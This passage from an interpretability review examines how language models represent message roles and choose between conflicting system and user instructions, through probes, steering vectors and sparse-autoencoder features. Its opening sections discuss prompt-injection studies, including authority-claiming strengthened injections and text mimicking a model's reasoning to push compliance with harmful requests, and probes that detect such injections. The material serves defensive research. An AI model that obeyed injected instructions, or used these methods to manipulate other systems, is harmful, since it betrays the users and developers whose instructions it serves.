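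A larger comparison uses prompt injection, where someone hides an instruction in content that the model is only supposed to process, such as a web page to summarise. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B on 2,000 such prompts each. Every prompt had a trusted task and a block of untrusted text, both in the user's message. Language-model judges found that Qwen obeyed the hidden instruction in 800 cases and Gemma in 569.

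They then trained role probes by the method of Ye and colleagues and averaged Systemness over up to 16 tokens of the untrusted text. They computed one AUC for the prompts in which the model obeyed that text and another for those in which it didn't, each against the same 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format. They did the same for four other internal signals:

| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
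|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemness of the untrusted text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention to the untrusted text instead of the task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe trained on tool-using agents to detect exposure to an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Readout of attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

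Compared with harmless prompts, untrusted text that the model obeyed stood out more clearly as system-like than untrusted text it ignored. The gap was substantial on Qwen (0.19) and small on Gemma (0.05). Because both groups were compared with harmless prompts and not with each other, these figures are not AUCs for telling obeyed text from ignored text.

The obeyed and ignored texts also differ in ways that could affect Systemness. Gupta and Tembey replaced some instructions that failed with strengthened versions that succeeded, which added a sentence claiming authority. The strengthened versions make up 234 of Gemma's 569 obeyed cases but 53 of Qwen's 800, so they can't explain much of the larger gap on Qwen. Length is a more serious concern. If Systemness falls at later token positions on these models, as it does on gpt-oss-20b, shorter texts would score higher simply because their tokens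 come earlier. Gupta and Tembey say that wording, length, source and type of attack may contribute to the differences, and they call their use of Systemness exploratory.

### Why presence and obedience come apart

The last two rows of the table show the opposite pattern from the first three. A probe trained to detect injected instructions did better on instructions the model ignored than on those it followed, by 0.26 on Qwen and 0.16 on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a blatant instruction produces a strong signal but is also easy for the model to recognise and reject, while a subtle one may produce a weaker signal and still shape the answer. If so, a high score can mean that the model has recognised the instruction as out of place and is therefore less likely to obey it.

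The exposure probe doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Its training labels also recorded only whether an injection was present, yet it scored higher on obeyed instructions in both models. What a probe learns apparently depends on the examples and the token position as well as the label.

Two other studies that Gupta and Tembey cite support the basic distinction. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and a probe had detected the exposure. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Qin and colleagues found that an injection detector separated attacks from clean prompts perfectly (AUC 1.00). The detector's score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUC of only 0.71, compared with 0.95 for a probe trained on success.

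The same applies to system prompts. A probe may detect "Answer in Khmer" with near certainty even when the model answers in French because the user demanded it. Systemness is more relevant to authority than a signal that the text is present, but it is linked to the model's behaviour only by correlation.

### Correlation and intervention

Ye and colleagues claim that role confusion, in which a model represents text as having a role other than its tagged one, is a cause of the model's behaviour and not just a correlate. Their main evidence is a dose-response relation between the two. In one experiment, they added text to harmful requests that imitated gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning and argued for compliance. They then reworded the text while keeping the argument. The original wording had 79% CoTness, and the model complied 61% of the time. The fully reworded text had 20% CoTness, and the model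 complied 10% of the time. Partial rewordings mostly fell in between.

The other experiment kept a command word for word the same in 1,000 trials and varied only the text around it, which often stated where the command came from. When Ye and colleagues grouped the trials by the command's Userness, the model obeyed it in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. They also fitted a regression that takes account of the role the surrounding text claimed:

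log-odds of obeying = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if it claimed the user role) − 0.64 (if it claimed the tool role)

For text whose claimed role was assistant (the baseline), this gives about a 10% chance that the model obeys at a Userness of zero and a 70% chance at 0.5. Userness evidently helps predict obedience even when the claimed role is known.

These experiments show that wording affects both behaviour and the role signal, because the experimenters chose the wording. But they don't establish that wording affects behaviour by changing the role signal. A rewording also changes how natural, forceful or suspicious a text seems, and any of these could affect obedience directly while Userness or CoTness changes at the same time. The regression rules out the claimed role as an explanation, but not these other properties.

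The missing test would keep the text fixed and change only the role signal. An experimenter would add the probe's system direction on the tokens of a system prompt and count how often the model follows the prompt over the user. Subtracting the direction should lower that count. The experiment would need random directions as a control. Adding the system direction on the tokens of a user's instruction would show whether Systemness gives authority to text that lacks the system tag.

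No published study appears to have edited the system-role direction in this way and measured compliance. The steering experiments in *Who is In Charge?* and in work by Balp-Straffon and colleagues derive their directions from conflicts between instructions, not from the same text under different role tags, so they don't test whether the system-role direction affects compliance.

The closest experiment is in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), which fits coordinates for message roles inside chat models and edits them. With their role coordinates removed, models asked who had written a message answered "you" at most 7% of the time in all seven configurations tested. Adding the coordinates to other messages moved the answers between 9 and 126% of the way across the gap, and this worked even in a user message without the assistant's formatting. These results show that role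 representations can causally affect what a model says about authorship, but the experiment didn't test whether they affect whose instructions it follows.

A role marker, such as the one that opens a message, is normally a single special token, but a tokenizer can also encode the same characters as several ordinary tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two encodings of markers inside tool results, keeping the text and number of tokens the same. Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens lowered obedience to the instruction inside them by 39 to 66 points on Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, but by at most 8 points on Qwen3-8B.

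This is a causal effect of how the model encodes a marker, with style held constant, but it may have little to do with the system role in particular. When Zhan and colleagues replaced only the marker's input vector with a different special token's, Llama still obeyed in 96% of cases, compared with 98% with the original. The special token seems to mark the start of a new message, and the role's name follows as an ordinary word.

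If tags barely move the role scores, we need to explain why markers can affect behaviour this much, and why Chen and colleagues could change how often models flagged an error by moving identical text to another role. One possible explanation is that Ye and colleagues measured role only on the words inside a message and discarded the tags, while the model can also attend to the tags themselves when it writes its answer. Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can identify the sender of the preceding message by looking up the role name after the latest genuine marker, whatever the message says. They don't prove that trained models use this method, and their tests suggest that models rarely rely on it alone.

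The words of a system prompt could therefore have only 5% Systemness while the model still attends to the tag when instructions conflict. Subtracting Systemness from those words would not remove the role information at the tag, so if compliance stayed the same, that would not show that the model doesn't use role. The experiment would also have to edit the activations at the tags.

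## Reading and steering the choice between conflicting instructions

Outcome signals track which of two conflicting instructions the answer will follow, and researchers have both read and changed them. Two studies of Llama-3.1-8B trained probes that use the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the answer will follow, then added a related direction while the model ran. Steering this model toward the system instruction is a demanding test, because the model has a strong tendency to follow the user instead. It followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts in the 41-pair benchmark.

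### A direction built from two kinds of conflict

In *Who is In Charge?*, Siqi Zeng expanded Geng and colleagues' benchmark to 120,000 prompts with conflicting constraints on language, word count, sentence count and keywords. In a quarter of the framings, the system message conflicted with the user's message. In the others, a single user message ranked the constraints using one of three social cues from Geng and colleagues: authority, expertise or consensus.

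The probes classified prompts by whether the reply followed the higher-ranked instruction, the lower-ranked one or neither. The reported AUC of more than 0.89 pools these three outcomes, so it can be high just because one outcome dominates. If 85% of replies followed the user and the rest split evenly between the other two outcomes, a classifier that ignored the activations and always output those frequencies would also score about 0.89. The paper reports no such baseline. The activations must still contribute something, because the score rose steeply over the early layers before levelling off near layer 10, and the frequencies are the same at every layer.

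Zeng also compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At layer 12, the system–user probe had a similarity of about zero with each of the three social-cue probes, which were similar to one another. All four came from the same fitting method, so the contrast probably reflects a real difference between the prompts, though not necessarily in how the model decides. The social-cue prompts share a layout that the system–user prompts lack, and a probe's weights depend on everything that varies in its training data. A more direct test would apply the system–user probe to social-cue conflicts and check whether it still predicts which instruction the model follows.

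For steering, Zeng subtracted one average activation from another:

v = μ(consensus) − μ(system–user)

Each μ is the mean activation at the last prompt token, taken from the output of layer 12's feed-forward network. Both averages include prompts with every outcome, so the direction separates the two kinds of prompt rather than the outcomes. Moving the activation for a system–user conflict towards the consensus average therefore need not make the model more obedient to the system, even though models follow the majority's instruction more often than the system's.

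Zeng tested the direction on a few pairs of prompts. In one, the system message asked for fewer than 5 words, the user asked for at least 30, and the question was what the capital of China is. As the strength rose from 2 to 7, the answer shrank from 47 words to 29, which satisfies neither instruction. At strength 8 the model wrote only that it was happy to provide a detailed answer, and at 10 the reply was ungrammatical. None of the replies printed for this prompt had fewer than 5 words. A random vector of the same length also shortened the reply at high strengths. When the system message asked for the long answer and the user for the short one, the direction again shortened the replies, contrary to the system message.

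In another pair, the system instruction was to use the word "like" at least 10 times, and the user instruction was to use it fewer than 2 times. Steering at strength 8 produced 20 uses. When the two instructions were swapped, the same strength produced 339, mostly in one repeated phrase.

Zeng concludes that the direction strengthens instruction following regardless of role, and suggests in the workshop abstract that it boosts whichever instruction the model already prefers. The printed cases support the conclusion that the effect does not depend on role. They are poor evidence that the direction strengthens instruction following, because some steered replies satisfied neither instruction and 339 repetitions could come from steering that makes text repetitive. Since the direction was not built from outcomes, its failure to favour the system instruction is weak evidence about whether a signal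 built from outcomes could.

### Predicting the winner

Balp-Straffon and colleagues did build their directions from outcomes. They took prompts in which the system and user messages held opposite constraints, recorded whether the reply followed the system or the user, and balanced the data so that each outcome made up half. They then found directions by three methods:

- **Difference in means (DiM):** θ = μ₊ − μ₋
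- **Covariance-corrected difference (IID-MM):** θ = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)
- **Logistic regression (LR):** θ is the weight vector w that best fits p = g(w · h + b), with a penalty on large weights

Here μ₊ is the mean activation when the reply followed the system prompt, and μ₋ is the mean when it followed the user. The covariance matrix Σ describes how activations vary among trials with the same outcome. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions along which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

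A probe might do well just by recognising the prompt, since some constraints are followed more often than others. To measure this, the team trained a classifier without activations, using only the constraint pair, the wording style of each message, and which constraint was in the system message. The table gives each method's peak balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes, where chance is 0.5.

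| Predictor | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DiM | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| LR | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| IID-MM | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The plain difference in means hardly improves on the metadata in any of the three models. IID-MM beats it by 16 to 20 points. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also shuffled the outcome labels on Llama, and accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498. This control matters because a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can fit even random labels on its training data. The control doesn't test whether the probe detects constraints, since shuffling destroys that information too.

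The 17-point gap on Llama probably overstates how much information the probe captures beyond the wording. Suppose a model tends to answer in plain English rather than JSON, whichever message contains the plain-English instruction. Predicting whether it follows the system or the user then requires combining the pair of constraints with their arrangement. The metadata classifier only adds a score for the pair to a score for the arrangement, and the arrangement score is the same for all 41 pairs. It therefore cannot represent preferences that favour the first constraint in some pairs and the second in others, whereas activations can easily encode them. A baseline with a separate score for every combination of pair and arrangement would be a fairer comparison.

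The replications also differ from the original in the token position where the probes performed best. On Llama, this was the last prompt token, before the answer began. On gpt-oss-20b, it was the first generated token. On Qwen, it was the last generated token, where a probe can recognise that the finished reply is in Spanish, which is much easier than predicting the language in advance. The Qwen figure in particular is therefore weak evidence of a signal that precedes the answer.

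Probes also generalised badly between categories of constraint. On Qwen, IID-MM probes trained on one category and tested on another averaged 0.50, which is chance, compared with 0.68 within a category. On gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 0.56 across categories and 0.65 within them. Even the within-category figures are far below the pooled peaks, so part of the pooled probes' accuracy may come from telling categories apart.

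A later experiment tested probes on whole pairs of instructions held out from training. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, put two "skills", files of rules for a coding agent, into one system prompt and examined replies that followed one file's own rules and dropped the other's. When a probe's training data included the same pair in the same order, it did no better than guessing that pair's usual winner, which was right 96 to 99% of the time. On unseen pairs, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 71%, while always guessing the first-listed file scored 74%. With only 16 pairs, the test could easily miss a modest general signal, but it shows how much an outcome probe's accuracy can benefit from training on the same conflicts.

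The three methods also produced very different directions. On Llama, the average absolute cosine similarity was 0.022 between DiM and IID-MM, 0.069 between DiM and LR, and 0.296 between IID-MM and LR. Two random vectors in the model's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012. Accurate probes do not all recover the same "outcome direction", so researchers have to choose among candidates when they run a steering experiment.

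### Probes at the end of the system message

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained probes at other positions, including the last token of the system message. On Qwen and gpt-oss, the probes trained on that token were accurate there. Balanced accuracy fell to between 0.47 and 0.53 when the team applied them elsewhere in the conversation, or applied probes trained elsewhere to that token.

The probe's accuracy at the end of the system message must come from learning which system instructions tend to win, because the conflict does not yet exist at that point. Attention in these models carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation there is the same whatever the user writes next. The system message is still informative in this benchmark because the conflicts come in fixed pairs, so a system message that asks for bullet points largely gives away what the user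 will ask for. Some of the accuracy of probes at the end of the prompt could also come from predicting the outcome from the content of the instructions.

In a single-turn conversation, a feature found on system text cannot track the outcome of a conflict, because the model has not yet read the conflicting instruction. It may track the system instruction, its role or how forcefully the developer worded it, and any of these may affect the outcome later. If an experimenter finds an outcome direction at the end of the prompt and adds it to the system text, they are therefore probably adding the wrong vector, and a null result would mean little.

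The failed transfer doesn't show that the model discards what it represents at the end of the system message. Attention transforms information as it moves it between positions, so the same information can reappear along a different direction. The probe's threshold may also contribute. If average activations differ between the two positions, every trial can fall on the same side of the threshold, which gives a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5 even if the probe still ranks the trials correctly. AUC would show whether the threshold is the problem, because it depends only on the ranking.

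### Raising system compliance

For steering, the team used four of the conflicts on Llama: JSON against plain English, bulleted against numbered lists, past against present tense, and opening with "Hello" against "Greetings". They trained one logistic-regression probe per conflict at layer 12, averaged the four, and rescaled the average to length one:

θ̄ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄) / ‖θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄‖

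They then either added a multiple of this vector to the activation, h′ = h + αθ̄, or set the activation's component along the vector to a chosen value T, h′ = h + (T − θ̄ · h)θ̄. They tested each conflict in two versions, one with each constraint in the system message, which gave eight conditions of 96 replies each.

Strong steering often breaks text, and a verifier can credit broken text by accident. With one direction, the raw system compliance rate reached 0.276 while 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops. The team therefore labelled each reply's quality by fixed rules and counted only the genuine ones:

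genuine compliance = genuine replies that follow the system / all genuine replies

| Direction added at layer 12 | Genuine system compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| One single-conflict probe, α = 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Mean of the four probes, α = 5 | 0.395 |
| Mean of the four probes, α = 7 | 0.530 |
| Mean of the four probes, component set to a matched value | 0.522 |
| IID-MM direction | 0.156 |

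The increase from 0.132 to 0.530 is large, and it grew steadily with steering strength before repetition became severe at α = 10. The 0.530 figure somewhat overstates the result because it excludes the replies that were filtered out, and fewer than 53% of all replies were both genuine and compliant. Six of the eight cells exceeded 0.65, and four of those had rates of 0.97, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.67, so a plain average over the cells would be at least 0.59. The pooled figure can be lower only if the filter removed more replies from cells with high compliance, so steering evidently damaged more text where it worked.

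Steering failed in two cases: when the system asked for JSON and the user for plain English, and when the system asked for the past tense and the user for the present. When these requests were swapped, compliance reached 0.85 for plain English and 0.95 for the present tense. For these two conflicts, the vector may simply push the model away from JSON and the past tense regardless of who asked for them, which would be a content effect.

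The other two conflicts are much better evidence. The same vector produced bullets when the system prompt specified bullets and numbers when it specified numbers. It also produced whichever opening words the system prompt specified. A fixed preference for one format cannot explain these results. The vector's effect must have depended on the text the model had been given, as expected if the vector shifted the choice between the instructions.

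The 0.95 for the present tense also includes verifier errors. The program checked only for past-tense verbs, so it passed replies written in the future tense. In one reply at α = 5, the model answered a question about saving money with "You will not be able to find any practical ways". If the present-tense cell supplied an eighth of the genuine replies, counting all of its replies as failures would lower the overall rate by about 0.12, and most of the increase would remain. Other steered replies followed the instruction but got worse in other ways. In one, the model began with "Hello", as the system prompt required, then said it couldn't engage in conversation and gave a shortened explanation of photosynthesis.

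Steering with the average of the four probes worked, although steering with the individual probes did not. At the same strength, the average reached 0.395, while the JSON probe alone scored 0.113, slightly below the unsteered rate. Each probe may combine a shared direction with a part specific to its own conflict, and averaging would partly cancel the specific parts. For example, if each probe had a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction and the specific parts were at right angles to one another, the average would have a cosine of 0.76. A push of the same length would then move the activation about 1.5 times as far along the shared direction.

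The average may instead combine four separate directions, each effective only on its own conflict. A single probe could then affect at most two of the eight cells, which would also keep its overall score low. The poor transfer between categories on Qwen and gpt-oss makes this plausible. Averaging three probes and using the result to steer the fourth conflict would distinguish the two explanations, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested the average only on the conflicts its probes came from. They also chose the best steering strength on those conflicts.

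### Accuracy and steering strength

The IID-MM direction separated the outcomes of the four conflicts better than any other direction at layer 12, yet steering with it barely raised compliance and caused refusals and repetition. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and trials where the model follows the system instruction average one unit higher than the other trials on the first coordinate and the same on the second. Among trials with the same outcome, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The difference in means is (1, 0), and the covariance-corrected direction is proportional to (1, −0.9).

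Subtracting most of the second coordinate from the first cancels noise in the first, which raises accuracy from 69% to 87% if the noise is normally distributed. However, steering with this corrected direction shifts the second coordinate almost as far as the first, even though the outcomes don't differ in the second. It also shifts the first coordinate about a quarter less than a vector of the same length along that coordinate alone.

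Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this trade-off on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. They varied the correction continuously:

θ(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

A small λ applies nearly the full correction, and a very large λ gives the plain difference in means. The comparison between directions held the side effect fixed, measured as the average change in the model's predictions on unrelated text. In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best when λ was near the average variance of the activations, and steering worked best with a λ at least ten times larger. For truthfulness, the best λ for probing gave a direction that steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, but much of that apparent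 exception came from using different texts for probing and steering.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues set λ to 0.000001, far below the average variance of about 0.01 that Sadeghi and Becker report for Llama at a nearby layer. The IID-MM direction therefore had almost the full correction, which is the setting least suited to steering, so its score of 0.156 is weak evidence against a causal role for the outcome signal. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not try adding the difference in means, which is usually the natural candidate for steering.

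Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared logistic regression with differences in means on Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that the expected split, in which one method is better for reading and the other for steering, comes partly from the data. Some readable signals may not yield a useful steering direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to steer whether answers succeed, including a probe's weight vector, a difference in means and three trained adapters. None consistently changed success on held-out questions, though the evaluations were small.

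### Whether the direction encodes the system role

In every conflict that Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered, the system's instruction came before the user's, so a direction that means "follow the earlier instruction" would produce the same results as one that means "follow the system". Steering the benchmark's control prompts, which put both constraints in one user message, would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the same vector made the model favour the first of two user instructions, it would not be specific to the system role.

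Razmara and colleagues showed that steering can shift a model's choice between instructions with the same role. They put two skill files in the system prompt and subtracted the average activation when the model chose the second-listed file from the average when it chose the first. They then added or subtracted the resulting direction to favour the file the model had not chosen. They computed the direction for each job from the other 15 jobs, and set the layer and strength using separate requests. Steering reversed the choice in 38% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B and in 48 to 49% on two Qwen models, while random directions of the same size reversed it in 0 to 3%.

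These controls are stricter than those in either study of system–user conflicts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report no random-direction control, although the weak effect of IID-MM suggests that steering in an arbitrary direction would not have raised compliance to 0.530. The skill-file result also supports a shared direction, since the direction worked on jobs that were not used to derive it. In the same experiment, the probe could not be shown to predict winners on unseen pairs, so a direction can apparently control a choice better than the matching probe predicts it.

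Related results come from conflicts that don't involve a system message. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) found that a difference-in-means direction tracked which of two contradictory documents a small Qwen model used for its answer, and that steering along this direction changed the model's choice. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* reports that a single vector made models more likely to keep to their original task when a prompt injection told them to do something else. Models may have a fairly general way of choosing among competing texts, and a text's role may be only one influence on that choice.

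Even for the choice itself, the evidence shows only sufficiency in the loose sense. Adding an outcome direction changed which instruction won on one model and four formatting conflicts, but the unsteered model may choose in another way. Other interventions can have an even larger effect. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) raised the same model's system compliance from 7–11% to 79–86% on Geng and colleagues' conflicts by rescaling what attention reads from each instruction, without adding a direction to the residual stream.

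To test whether the direction is necessary, an experimenter would remove it when the model is about to follow the system instruction and see whether the model follows the user instead. Llama-3.1-8B's low compliance of 0.132 made it a good subject for steering but makes it a poor one for this test, because removing the direction could reduce compliance only slightly. Balp-Straffon and colleagues do show one reply steered the opposite way, but the model was already obeying the user's request for JSON and only produced a more elaborate JSON object. Gemma-4-31B had the largest system advantage in their benchmark, so the test would have far more room to show an effect there.

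## Sparse-autoencoder features that respond to instructions and settings

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in this literature have dictionaries of 16,000 to 2 million features, so researchers have to search for the few that relate to an instruction. The search method affects what kind of feature they find.

### Searching a dictionary

Most searches compare which features are active on many prompts with and without an instruction. For "Answer in Khmer", researchers would keep the features that become active only when that sentence is present. But the prompts with the sentence are also longer, contain the word "answer" and mention Khmer, so the search would also keep features that respond to any of these rather than to the instruction's meaning. To find features that track a message's role, researchers would need a stricter comparison, between the same sentence in a system message and in a user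 message.

Researchers also read the texts that activate a feature most. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows these texts for published SAEs, along with short labels written by language models. Another method, the logit lens, applies the model's output weights to the feature's direction and lists the words that the feature would directly make more likely. These can be quite different from the words that activate the feature.

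When a setting is a number, such as a word limit, researchers can vary it in the prompt and correlate it with each feature's activation. A high correlation is weak evidence by itself that a feature represents the setting, since any feature that represents quantities should produce one.

Another method compares a chat model with the base model it came from. Models learn to follow system prompts mostly in chat training, so a feature that appears only after this training is a reasonable candidate. However, this training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to write in an assistant's tone, and most of the new features may relate to those behaviors.

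### Fifteen features for one instruction

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, used the contrast method to find features for translation, summarising and including a keyword. They then tested whether those features could replace the instruction. The procedure had four steps:

1. They built 800 pairs of prompts for each instruction. One prompt in each pair held a sentence and the instruction, such as "Translate the sentence to French", and the other held only the sentence.
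2. They worded every instruction in six ways, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese. A vector from a single wording had barely worked when they rephrased the instruction.
3. They scored each feature j by how often the instruction switched it on: Cⱼ = (pairs in which j is active only with the instruction) / 800.
4. They took the 15 features with the highest scores and added them to the residual stream at the last token, with no instruction in the prompt:

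h′ = h + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α₁₅d₁₅, where αⱼ = μⱼ + βsⱼ

Here dⱼ is the feature's direction, μⱼ is its average activation when the instruction is present, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of that activation. In the main experiments β was 0, so each feature was added at its usual strength. The method worked with values of β from −1 to 1 on the Gemma models but only from −0.1 to 0.1 on Llama-3.1-8B.

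GPT-4o-mini graded the outputs. Strict accuracy counts those that completely follow the instruction. Loose accuracy also counts those that contain keywords from the instruction without following it.

| French translation, 15 features | Strict accuracy | Loose accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 25, instruction after the sentence | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 25, instruction before the sentence | 0.14 | 0.47 |
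| Gemma-2-2b, layer 24 | not given | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last layer | about 0.30 | about 0.65 |

Gemma-2-9b did slightly better than Gemma-2-2b on all five tasks. He and colleagues report over 30% strict accuracy across tasks, although their detailed French figures for Gemma-2-2b are lower. They also emphasise that loose accuracy nearly matches the accuracy achieved with a written instruction. That comparison is too generous, because 41% of the Gemma-2-2b outputs earned only loose credit, and one printed example of these repeatedly asks for something to be translated into French. For the keyword task, "To Include Sunday in text, please provide more information" also passed.

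Steering with one feature gave zero accuracy, even when the texts that activated it were plainly about translation. Performance stayed near zero with fewer than five features, peaked at 15 and declined towards 30. He and colleagues conclude that an instruction is made up of several concepts. SAEs also tend to split a single concept into several features, so some of the 15 may represent parts of the same concept.

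Other features probably respond to the instruction's wording. The activating texts for three of the 15 features all contain "sentence" or "sentences", a word that occurs in two of the three English versions of the instruction. Varying the wording removes features tied to one phrasing but not those tied to words that most phrasings share. The study lacked two useful controls, an unrelated instruction about a sentence and 15 random features at matched strengths.

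### Steering at the last layer

He and colleagues took their features from the last layer, and they argue that this layer has a critical role in following instructions. When they moved the intervention one layer earlier, loose accuracy fell by about half, and features from layers 21 to 23 produced repetitive, irrelevant text. The architecture suggests a simpler explanation. Layer 25 is the last of Gemma-2-2b's 26 layers, so no later layer can read an edit to its output. The edit can only change the scores from which the model picks its next word. Apart from an overall rescaling, the change for a word w is roughly:

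change in score(w) ≈ c · u(w) · (α₁d₁ + … + α₁₅d₁₅)

The vector u(w) holds the model's output weights for that word, and c comes from the final normalisation. Since the strengths are fixed, the edit favours the same words at every step. According to the logit lens, one of the 15 features promotes "French", "France" and "Paris", and another promotes ordinary French words such as "bienfaits" and "attentes". A constant push towards French words could start a reply in French, and the model would then continue in French because its own preceding text is French. A push towards "French" and "translation" would produce the many outputs that mention the task without doing it.

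The experiment therefore shows that these features can promote suitable words, but it can't show that the model uses them to interpret an instruction, because the model has almost nothing left to compute at that depth.

The effect of position can also be explained by the fact that the steering vector is taken from the last token. That token is part of the instruction when the instruction follows the sentence, but a whole sentence separates them when the instruction comes first. The unsteered model also scored higher with the instruction last when given the instruction in words (0.75 against 0.56). A system prompt always has the lower-scoring order, usually with much more text in between, and the study did not use any system messages.

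### One feature at a time

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma-2-9b-it with single features. Xie listed the features most active at the last token when the prompt included the instruction, then removed those also among the most active without it. Xie compared each remaining feature with the mean difference in activations between prompts with and without the instruction.

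| Required format | Label of the feature | Single feature | Mean difference | Prompt wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | JSON (three features) | 43.9%, 25.6%, 0% | 97.6% | 67.1% (only the word "JSON" added) |
| Capital letters | Rules in user agreements | 81.6% | 65.5% | 70.1% (full instruction) |
| Lower case | Unrelated to letter case (two features) | 91.1%, 92.2% | 95.6% | 80.0% (full instruction) |

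The labels did not reliably predict what the features did. All three features with JSON labels steered worse than the mean difference, and one of them had no effect. Features whose labels had no connection with letter case changed it in most replies. The label about user agreements may be incomplete rather than wrong, since such agreements often contain passages in capitals.

However, the figures for letter case may be inflated. Xie used a constant steering strength in these tests and reports that constant steering often makes a model repeat a single word. A reply that repeats one lower-case word would pass a check for lower case but not a check for JSON.

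Xie found no distinctive feature for the instruction to include a particular word, since nearly the same features were most active with and without it. Such an instruction names a different word each time, so a fixed direction could at most represent "include the word mentioned earlier", and the model would still have to retrieve the word. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) draws a related distinction between features that concern a stable concept, such as Paris, and features that may support an operation, such as copying or applying a rule, on whatever values the prompt supplies. Many system prompts consist mostly of rules that call for such operations, and a search for features with recognisable topics would tend to miss the features that support them.

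### Features at the template tokens

If a model stores role information at the role tags, an SAE must represent those tokens well to reveal it. Developers usually train SAEs on equal-length blocks of general text, which contain few or no chat templates. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on whole conversations in each model's own template, a method they call FAST. They compared it with training on blocks of general text and on blocks of the same chat data.

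On Qwen2.5-7B, autoencoders trained on blocks of general text had about 23 times the squared error of those trained with FAST when reconstructing template tokens, and autoencoders trained on blocks of chat data had 1.8 times the error. Most of the improvement evidently comes from training on chat data, and keeping conversations whole adds less. On Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o found a clear pattern in the activating texts of 21.1% of FAST features, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for the two alternatives.

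Li and colleagues then looked for features tied to the template. For each of several tokens, including message markers and the words "user" and "assistant", they recorded activations on 1,000 prompts and chose the feature with the highest average. On Qwen2.5-7B, feature 13794 averaged about 40 on the marker that opens a message and 37 on "user", but less than 4 on "assistant". The feature may track the role, but it could also track the start of the input, since the opening marker and "user" both occur there when a conversation has no system message, while "assistant" always comes later. They didn't study the word "system", so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

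When Li and colleagues amplified the feature, answers became more detailed and engaging at moderate strengths and repetitive at high ones. They infer that such features regulate the coherence and organisation of an answer. The evidence for this is weak, because they used ten questions, present only three of them, and did not measure whether the model followed instructions. They also report that Qwen benefits over a wider range of strengths than Llama-3.1-8B, but the two scales are not comparable. The Llama feature normally averages 4.4, so its useful range of 15 to 25 is three to six times its normal level, while a strength of 50 on Qwen is only slightly above normal.

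### Features that appear in chat training

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE for comparing two models. It learns one dictionary for both, and each feature has a single activation but a separate direction in each model. Researchers count a feature as chat-only if its direction has almost no length in the base model and substantial length in the chat model.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the original crosscoder method overcounts features that are new to the chat-tuned model. Its training penalises the length of every direction, which can shrink a base-model direction to zero even though the base model has the feature. Training can also represent a shared concept with different features in the two models, so that one of them looks new. An alternative training rule, BatchTopK, which has no length penalty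 and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, largely removed both errors in Gemma 2 2B.

With the improved crosscoder, 40% of chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activations on those tokens. Other chat-only features responded to requests for a summary, requests for a particular reply length, harmful requests, or false statements by the user. The summary and reply-length features plausibly track the content of instructions.

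To test whether chat-only features matter, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid. They took the base model's activation h(base) at layer 13, added a set S of features with their chat-model directions, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

h(S) = h(base) + Σ zⱼdⱼ(chat), summed over the features j in S

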